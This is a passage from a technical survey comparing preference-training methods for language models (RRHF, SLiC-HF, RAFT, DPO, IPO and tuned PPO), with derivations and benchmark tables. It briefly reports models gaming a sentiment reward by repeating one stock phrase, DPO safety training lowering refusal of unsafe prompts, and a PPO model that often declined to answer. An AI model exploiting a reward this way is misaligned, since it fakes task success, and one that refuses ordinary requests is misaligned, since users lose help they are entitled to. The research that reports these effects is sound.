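The human comparison avoids that problem but is too small to establish equality. Excluding ties, annotators preferred RRHF in 27 of 52 cases, which is consistent with a true preference rate from roughly 40% to 65%. Pairs of annotators also agreed on only 57.7% of a shared set of examples.

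A smaller experiment with film reviews gives some support to the claim that RRHF performs about as well as PPO. GPT-2 continued partial reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, online RRHF scored 0.635 and PPO 0.626. Without a KL penalty, RRHF reached 0.990 against PPO's 0.796, but it did so by recommending the film in the same words across different reviews. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model, did not reveal this repetition.

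### SLiC-HF and RAFT

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a similar loss to OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data. For a preferred summary y_w and a rejected one y_l, the ranking part is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)).

SLiC-HF uses total log probability, where RRHF uses the average, and its loss stays active until the preferred summary's log probability leads by a margin δ. An imitation term keeps the model close to the SFT model. The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on OpenAI's human comparisons. Separately, they trained it on pairs of its own summaries, with the better one in each pair chosen by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model trained on the same comparisons.

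The ranking model ranked the SFT model's summaries above the human-written references 44.96% of the time. Training directly on the human comparisons raised this to 82.92%, and training on the model's own summaries raised it to 86.21%. Fixed pairs worked far better here than in RRHF's experiment. One likely reason is that the data was better relative to the starting model. Imitating the preferred summaries raised the score of Zhao and colleagues' SFT model to 51.65%, while fine-tuning Alpaca on the preferred dialogue replies had lowered its reward from −1.18 to −1.46. Training directly on the human comparisons was less stable, though. The summaries kept getting longer during training, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to choose a stopping point.

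In a human evaluation, raters preferred the SLiC-HF model trained on its own ranked summaries to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. When an ordinary reward model replaced the ranking model, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both SLiC-HF models wrote slightly longer summaries, and at equal length their win rates were similar to PPO's. Their ranking and reward models also had 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion, so the systems differed in more than the optimiser.

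Reward rAnked FineTuning, or *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), uses repeated rejection sampling instead of a ranking loss, with K answers sampled for each prompt in every round. On the Helpful and Harmless data, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had a mean reward of 0.772 after SFT, 2.077 after PPO and 2.294 after RAFT with K = 32. These scores are not comparable with RRHF's, which come from a different reward model. Human evaluators preferred RAFT to this PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, but the margin fell to 44 to 32 when the PPO model had a weaker KL penalty.

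Yuan and colleagues found that imitating the best answer gave weak results after a single round, so RAFT's result suggests that repeated rounds of fresh sampling can make up for the lack of a ranking loss. Dong and colleagues tuned PPO's learning rate and KL coefficient, but memory limits led them to train PPO with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. RAFT took five to seven hours, depending on K, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

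### Later comparisons that include RRHF

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) addressed two weaknesses of the original test by tuning PPO carefully and scoring every method with a reward model that wasn't used in training. On the Helpful and Harmless data, with Llama 2 7B, the SFT model scored 0.532, RRHF 0.523, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Even the simplest version of PPO tested scored 0.706. GPT-4 preferred RRHF's answers to the SFT model's in 29 of 100 cases and the SFT model's in 34. PPO beat the SFT model by 58 to 13.

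These results are strong evidence against parity, but they may not show RRHF at its best. Xu and colleagues classify RRHF as a method without an explicit reward function, and they give training details for DPO and PPO but not for RRHF. If they trained it only on the dataset's pairs, they used the version that had already failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

There is no settled way to classify RRHF. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) places it with RAFT among online methods, although the basic version generates no new answers once training starts. Later experiments often use a reduced form with two answers per prompt and an adjustable weight on the imitation loss. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), for example, lists six candidate weights between 0.01 and 10, whereas Yuan and colleagues used 1.

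*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared this two-answer form with SLiC-HF and DPO on the same pairs. It used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own, with a correction for length. The win rates below are for two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained on an existing dataset and the other on pairs of its own answers that a separate model had ranked.

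| Method | Existing pairs | Pairs of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

RRHF improved on the starting model both times and came close to DPO when the pairs contained the model's own answers. The two starting models differed, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of those answers. RRHF was also not close to DPO with Llama 3 8B. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces figures from the SimPO study in which that starting model scored 26.0%. Training on pairs of its own answers, labelled by a stronger reward model, raised the score to 37.9% with RRHF and 48.2% with DPO.

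Meng and colleagues did not include PPO. In a fair test of the original claim, RRHF would train on several fresh answers per prompt, ranked by the same reward model used to train a well-tuned PPO, and people or an independent model would judge the results. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues report such a test.

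## DPO: training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO's loss, which needs only preference pairs and a reference model, from the KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises. The ranking losses in RRHF and SLiC-HF have no exact connection to that objective.

### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt x, maximising the KL-penalised objective is the same as minimising the average, over answers y that the policy π generates, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution,

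π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible answer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise becomes

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)) − log Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

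In the presentation example, the reward model gave answer B a score of 1.2 and answer A a score of 0.2. If the SFT model writes both equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy writes B about 2.7 times as often as A. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but they had no practical way to compute Z(x) for a language model, which can write an astronomical number of different answers. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

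r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. Putting the policy in training in place of π* and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

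loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from ordinary RLHF, with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this expression the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than under the reference model.

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities that the model being trained and a reference model assign to two existing answers. Lambert notes that developers can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts, which removes that model from memory and roughly halves peak memory use.

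### What the derivation guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Such a shift can give any reward function the form of an implicit reward if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

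*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) summarises the original result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the minimum of its loss. The argument also assumes that the policy can take any form, and it concerns the best solutions, which a real training run may not find.

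DPO and PPO need not produce the same model from the same finite set of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the DPO loss depends on the probabilities of at most 20,000 answers, and the probabilities of all other answers depend on how the network generalises. A separate reward model also has to generalise, but it may do so differently. PPO then uses the reward model to score answers from the current policy and measures the KL penalty on those answers. DPO includes the coefficient β but doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the answers it would now generate.

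### What an update does

The gradient of the loss explains how DPO changes the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the update for one pair is proportional to

β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

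The DPO update looks like a policy gradient that gives the preferred and rejected answers advantages of equal size and opposite sign. But the answers come from a dataset, and the policy may no longer be likely to write either of them.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried the older unlikelihood method, which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation it produced gibberish, including a summary that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

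Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log ratio log(π/π_ref) is +2 for the preferred answer B and −1 for the rejected answer A. B is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and A is about 0.37 times as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. Before training, both log ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69. The weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43, so this pair still has most of its initial influence.

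### When preferred answers become less likely

Now suppose the log ratios are −2 for B and −5 for A. The difference is again 3, so the margin is still 0.3 and the loss is still 0.55. But B is now about a seventh as likely as under the reference model. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so some answers outside the pair have become more likely, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

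Several teams observed this in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and studied which answers gain the lost probability. In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They trained on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens, so neither conflicting examples nor long answers could be responsible. The preferred token's probability still fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point.

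Some of these drops were harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, however, training could favor an answer with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely.

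Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model chooses tokens. The model compares an internal vector for the text so far with a stored vector for each token, and a closer match means a higher probability. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may match a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning better than the preferred one.

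For longer answers, the researchers used the model's internal vectors to measure how similar the two answers in a pair are. They called this measure the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They then trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training lowered the probability of the preferred answers more in groups with higher CHES scores, and raised it in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

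The most worrying result was that safety training with DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The team had each model answer every prompt twice and labelled refusals as preferred. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%.

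Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss, as RRHF does, also prevented the decline but helped less. The same algorithm therefore produced a safer or less safe model depending on which pairs it was trained on.

The model itself generated both answers in each pair, so collecting on-policy samples before training is not enough to prevent the problem. Collecting them during training might be. As harmful answers became more likely, PPO would generate some of them and, if the reward model scored refusals higher, make them less likely again. Lambert lists displacement as one possible reason online methods can outperform DPO, but adds that its practical effect is not well understood.

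Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which displacement accompanies a real error. DPO wrongly infers high rewards for answers missing from the data, and the probabilities of answers in the data fall as a result. Avoiding this overfitting requires a large β, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

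Later evidence suggests that the fall in probability is a poor measure of quality by itself. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained speech generators to prefer recordings of human readers to their own output. In one model, DPO with β at 0.1 lowered the likelihood of every human recording tested, while the word error rate, which measures intelligibility, rose from 3.87% to 4.59%. With β at 0.01, the error rate rose to 29.78%. Two related losses that made the human recordings more likely kept it below 3.8%. Across all the experiments, however, the recordings sometimes became more likely while intelligibility worsened, and sometimes became less likely while it improved.

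### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from openings of 2 to 8 tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs from each set of four, and marked the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. They then trained policies in 22 runs, using several methods and settings, and plotted each policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model.

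DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly instead of those of a learned reward model. This is stronger evidence that PPO was poorly optimized than that preference pairs are valuable. By the derivation above, the optimal policy for the true reward has the highest possible reward at a given KL divergence. This version of PPO was trained on the true reward, so it must have stopped well short of that optimum if DPO beat it.

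For summarisation, the team started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n's.

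PPO was much more sensitive than DPO to sampling temperature. As temperature rose towards 1, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J. The RLHF objective concerns answers sampled from the unadjusted policy, which means at temperature 1, so PPO's weakness there may be another sign of incomplete training.

The team also had people and GPT-4 compare summaries from several models with those from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. They told GPT-4 either to choose the summary that better covered the important points or to consider conciseness as well.

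| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple instruction | GPT-4, concise instruction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

The 58% figure comes from 272 responses. If these were independent, the true rate is probably between about 52% and 64%, which favours DPO but doesn't show a large advantage. GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO when given the simple instruction. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise instruction for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it agreed better with people's overall preferences.

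The DPO and PPO summarisers also summarised news articles, a kind of text that neither had seen in preference training. With both sampling at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. PPO did worse even though it had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which is mild evidence against the idea that a policy needs a separate reward model and fresh samples to generalise.

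The dialogue experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Of the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's preferred replies, and it did about as well as best-of-128. But the experiment has no working PPO baseline, because the team could not find settings that made a publicly available PPO model better than the base Pythia model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

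These experiments show that a simple loss on fixed pairs can improve greatly on SFT. They are weaker evidence that DPO equals or beats PPO, because the comparison depends on how well the team ran PPO. When Xu and colleagues later tuned PPO carefully on the same dialogue data, it scored higher than DPO.

### The IPO objection

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a weakness in the loss itself. The KL penalty has no effect when labellers always prefer answer B to answer A. The Bradley–Terry model can give B a 100% chance of winning only if B's reward exceeds A's by an infinite amount, so the optimal policy gives A a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

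Few real preferences are that certain, but limited data can make them appear so. If 80% of people would prefer B, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every observed preference is 100%. The DPO loss for such a pair has no minimum, so training can always reduce it by widening the margin between the two answers.

RLHF starts from the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry model, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model prevents this in practice. Developers regularise the reward model and limit its training, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still works when PPO optimises the policy. In their view, a separate reward model is useful partly because it fits the preference data imperfectly, and DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward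 model.

RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, raising the probability of winning from 50% to 60% counts about as much as raising it from 99% to 99.3%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the gain from moving away from the reference model is limited.

The resulting loss uses h, the difference between the log ratios of the two answers:

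h = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

In the form given by *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the loss for a pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the part of β. The loss has a minimum at a definite value of h. With τ at 0.1, that value is 5. The example pair with log ratios of +2 and −1 has h = 3 and a loss of 4, so training increases the difference. At h = 7 the loss is again 4, and training reduces it. DPO would continue to increase it in both cases.

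With the squared loss, the preferred answer can still become less likely, because log ratios of −2 and −5 also give h = 3 and so the same loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes the general point that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping each of them near the reference model. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

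DPO's developers replied mainly with modifications and experiments. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 90% probability to the recorded choice. This is a margin of about 2.2, so the loss no longer rewards separating the answers without limit. Developers can also stop training early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

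Their experiments used only small artificial problems. In December 2023, Archit Sharma, one of DPO's developers, posted a comparison of DPO, IPO and cDPO on the Helpful and Harmless data. The three had similar win rates. This suggests that ordinary precautions such as short training can keep the problem small, though a result on one dataset doesn't refute the mathematical argument.

### The debate of late 2023

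For several months after DPO was published, there were few results beyond the original experiments, which used models of at most 6 billion parameters. This lasted until October 2023, when *Zephyr* (2023) introduced a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the user asks to be roasted. The SFT model produced a list of insults. After DPO, the model offered "constructive criticism" and suggested areas for improvement, a more polite response that did not fully meet the request.

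In November 2023, the Allen Institute for AI released Tulu 2, including a version with 70 billion parameters trained with DPO. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* quotes at length, reports that training was stable at that size. The model won 95.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of open-ended answers, compared with 89.4% for an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After DPO, scores for factual knowledge and reasoning barely changed, answers became longer, and performance in languages other than English fell significantly.

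These models showed that DPO could work at scale. Neither project measured its reported gains against a matched PPO run, so it is unclear whether PPO would have worked better. Both projects also used UltraFeedback, whose preference labels came from GPT-4, so DPO's success here relied on preference data that did not come directly from humans.

The dispute became public in late November. Lambert, who worked on Tulu 2, described it in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. On 21 November, the researcher Raj Ammanabrolu argued that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it lacks exploration and a reward. Over the following days, DPO's developers defended the method and proposed experiments, and Sasha Rush asked whether anything about PPO was inherently necessary for modern RLHF.

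Two sets of results seemed to favour online reinforcement learning. One came from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers got strong results with online methods once they had found good settings, and they chose a model trained with one of these methods, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment. Their preliminary DPO run produced no significant improvement. But they had started from OpenChat 3.5, which had already been through a different kind of offline preference training, and they suggested that this left DPO with little to add. If so, the result is stronger evidence for training on fresh samples after offline training than for using fresh samples instead of it.

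Nvidia researchers using their own HelpSteer dataset found that PPO did slightly better than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and on a few other benchmarks. The learning rate controls the size of each training update, and they set it to 9 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. Successful DPO projects used far lower rates, such as 5 × 10⁻⁷, so Lambert did not consider the comparison conclusive.

The need for such low learning rates was one reason for the delay between DPO's publication and the first widely used models trained with it. Rafailov and colleagues had used 10⁻⁶ and reported almost no tuning, which made the method look easier to apply than it was. Small updates may also help supply the restraint that the loss lacks, since they limit how far training can separate the answers in a pair before it ends.

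*RLHF without RL* makes the most general case against reinforcement learning. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, an agent gets new information from its environment. In RLHF, PPO's new answers and their scores add no human judgment, so the paper concludes that supervised learning and reinforcement learning are equivalent here in terms of information. It is correct about the source of the information, but the finite-data problem shows that two methods can get different results from the same information.

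Lambert took neither side. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tulu 2 to their data and to a search for good settings, and thought that poor datasets, tools and evaluations were holding back open research more than the choice of optimiser was. DPO's simplicity mattered because it allowed many more people to experiment. He noted that the leading laboratories trained separate reward models, and asked whether that separation helped make RLHF stable at scale. In Interconnects, he called for direct comparisons with shared code and fully reported settings to settle the matter, and expected this to take at least another six months.

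## Tuned PPO against DPO on the same preference data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues published the kind of comparison Lambert had asked for. They tuned PPO on dialogue and programming tasks, trained DPO models to compare it with, and released their PPO code. PPO did better than DPO in nearly every test. They also give a theoretical reason to expect this, but it is less convincing than the experiments.

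### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

The theoretical argument assumes that the reward model reaches the lowest possible loss on the preference pairs and that PPO then finds the best policy for that reward model. The derivation of DPO shows that two answers' implicit rewards under this policy differ by exactly as much as their reward-model scores, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because the reward model could have learned any policy's implicit reward. Any policy that PPO finds under these assumptions therefore also minimizes the DPO loss.

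The reverse is false, as a small example demonstrates. Suppose only three answers are possible. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never writes y₃. The data consist of one pair, in which a labeller preferred y₁ to y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ and y₂ the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β).

This has its minimum at b = 0 for any a above zero. The sensible policy (1, 0, 0) reaches the minimum, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which produces y₃ 90% of the time although the data contain nothing about it. PPO cannot arrive at the second policy because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that produces an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar three-answer case.

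The example depends on that zero, but a language model gives every answer some probability. If y₃ has a nonzero reference probability, the converse also holds. A policy that minimises the DPO loss is then the ideal PPO policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward minimises the reward model's loss, so the two methods have the same set of solutions. DPO still has bad solutions, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that they include policies with nearly all their probability on answers absent from the data. But a reward model that happened to overrate y₃ could also lead PPO to such a policy. For real language models, the theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible solutions each method will find.

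Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They prove that under DPO, an unseen answer that starts at zero probability stays there in a simplified model where training on one answer has no direct effect on the scores of others. DPO would then reach (1, 0, 0) in the example, as PPO does. Real networks share parameters between answers, so the simplified model omits one way for probability to reach unseen answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers during DPO training and found that it gradually fell, so other answers gained probability.

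Xu and colleagues also tested their argument on small neural networks, with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO kept them unlikely and found the best policy. The researchers credit the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues built a less extreme version, with 20 prompts and 20 answers, and found that leaving out more of the data did not consistently lower DPO's reward. It was 4.28 with no answers excluded, 3.98 with 20% excluded and 4.71 with 40% excluded. Ma and colleagues suspect the problem is severe only when all answers except the best are equally bad.

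### Safety training from different starting models

The most detailed tests on a real language model use SafeRLHF, a dataset with more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry has two answers to a question, with labels for which is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into a single preference for the more helpful answer if both were safe, and for the safer answer otherwise.

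The starting model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the general instruction data used to train Alpaca. The preference dataset's official evaluation models, which were not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the preference dataset.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca data | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
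| DPO after more SFT, on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on new answers, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on new answers, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca-trained model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after more SFT, on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

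Before the second round of SFT, the model had seen little text like the answers in SafeRLHF. Xu and colleagues think this mismatch explains DPO's poor first result, and the extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. PPO's safety rate was already close to 100%. The extra SFT improved helpfulness by similar amounts for both methods, 2.57 points for DPO and 2.78 for PPO. Imitating safe answers also teaches safety directly, so the closer match with the data was not the only cause of DPO's safety improvement.

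Removing pairs of two unsafe answers made the DPO model safer and more helpful. Such a pair trains the model to favor one unsafe answer over another. Removing pairs of two safe answers as well made the model even safer but much less helpful, because those were the pairs whose labels depended on helpfulness.

PPO responded differently to the same filtering. Without the unsafe pairs, its helpfulness rose to 5.88 but its safety rate fell to 92.6%. With both kinds of pairs removed, its safety rate was 94.9% and its helpfulness was −8.04. The reward model trained on the remaining pairs had learned only about safety, and the policy often declined to answer. On this data, DPO was slightly safer than PPO and far more helpful.

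This matters for the study's main SafeRLHF result, in which DPO has a safety rate of 95.8% and a helpfulness score of −2.86, while PPO has 99.5% and 1.69. The DPO figures match those from the doubly filtered data, but the PPO figures match those from the full data. A better-matched comparison, with the full data and the extra SFT for both methods, favours PPO even more strongly. PPO then has a safety rate of 99.6% and a helpfulness score of 4.47, while DPO has 71.8% and −1.62.

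In each round of DPO, the researchers sampled new answers from the model, labeled them with a learned reward model, and used the resulting model as the reference for the next round. Safety reached PPO's level by the second round, at 99.7%. Helpfulness stayed near −3, so new answers and a reward model were not enough to reproduce PPO's result.

### Three settings that PPO needed

Xu and colleagues began with an ordinary PPO implementation and a batch size of 64 answers, then added three changes in turn.

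Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation. For example, advantages of 6, −2, −2 and −2 become about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Multiplying every reward by ten would give the same normalised numbers, so the size of an update no longer depends on the reward's scale.

A larger batch of 512 answers makes each update less noisy, which is especially useful when success is rare. If 1% of a model's programs work, a batch of 64 contains no working program about half the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one.

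The last change updates the reference model slowly, making its parameters a running average of the policy's, with recent versions counting for more. The KL penalty still discourages sudden changes, but it no longer holds the policy close to the original SFT model. Xu and colleagues think that holding it there can hurt performance on hard tasks. Their best PPO models were therefore not maximising the fixed-reference objective from which DPO derives.

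The researchers tested each change with Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and with Code Llama 34B on two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The APPS figures below give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. The CodeContests figures are based on up to 1,000 programs per problem.

| | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
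|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On the programming problems, basic PPO scored below the SFT model, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that reinforcement learning damages the model. With three changes, PPO more than doubled the SFT model's score on competition problems. Xu and colleagues say large batches helped most, although normalisation added more in these columns. Because they made the changes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would contribute alone.

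In the dialogue column, by contrast, basic PPO already achieved 94% of the total gain and scored well above DPO's 0.611. The three settings therefore cannot explain why Rafailov and colleagues found no working PPO baseline for the same dialogues. Their publicly available PPO model may have had a worse reward model or other poor settings. Xu and colleagues' results support the general suspicion that early PPO baselines were weak, but don't identify what was wrong with each one.

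PPO was also sensitive to the KL coefficient β. On the dialogues, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, but DPO's only from 0.611 to 0.597. With no KL penalty, PPO scored 0.705. This fits poorly with the theoretical argument that the KL penalty protects PPO from unseen answers. PPO kept most of its lead over DPO without the penalty, so on this dataset the lead must come largely from something else.

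### Dialogue and code results

Repeated DPO on new answers scored 0.678 on the dialogues, closing about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The direct comparisons were closer than the reward scores suggest. People judged 100 comparisons between PPO and each version of DPO. PPO beat ordinary DPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties, and repeated DPO by 38 to 33, with 29 ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results were similar, at 42 to 30 and 36 to 28. PPO's lead over ordinary DPO in the human comparisons is just about compatible with no real difference, and the human comparisons with repeated DPO show no clear winner.

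For the programming tasks, the researchers replaced preferences with tests. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO on APPS, they sampled five programs per problem from the model and used the tests to form pairs of working and failing programs. If none of the five worked, they took a correct solution from the dataset. The results for introductory problems, with five attempts each, were as follows.

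| Code Llama model | SFT | DPO on sampled programs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat DPO at every model size, but it improved on SFT only with the two larger ones. DPO never improved on SFT, even though the labels from the tests had almost no errors.

The results were most extreme on CodeContests. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, which were narrowed down to 10 using the public tests, and a problem counted as solved if any of the 10 passed the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for SFT and 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system. DPO trained on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs solved none, and after one pass through the data it was writing meaningless fragments of code. DPO trained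 on newly sampled programs solved 3.2%.

Another APPS experiment suggests that DPO does worse partly because the preference data differ from what the model generates. DPO averaged 0.24% when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 12.8% when it started from the SFT version, whose programs were closer to those in the preference data. PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1% from the same starting points. PPO learns from programs that the current model generates, so a poor match between the model and an existing dataset matters less.

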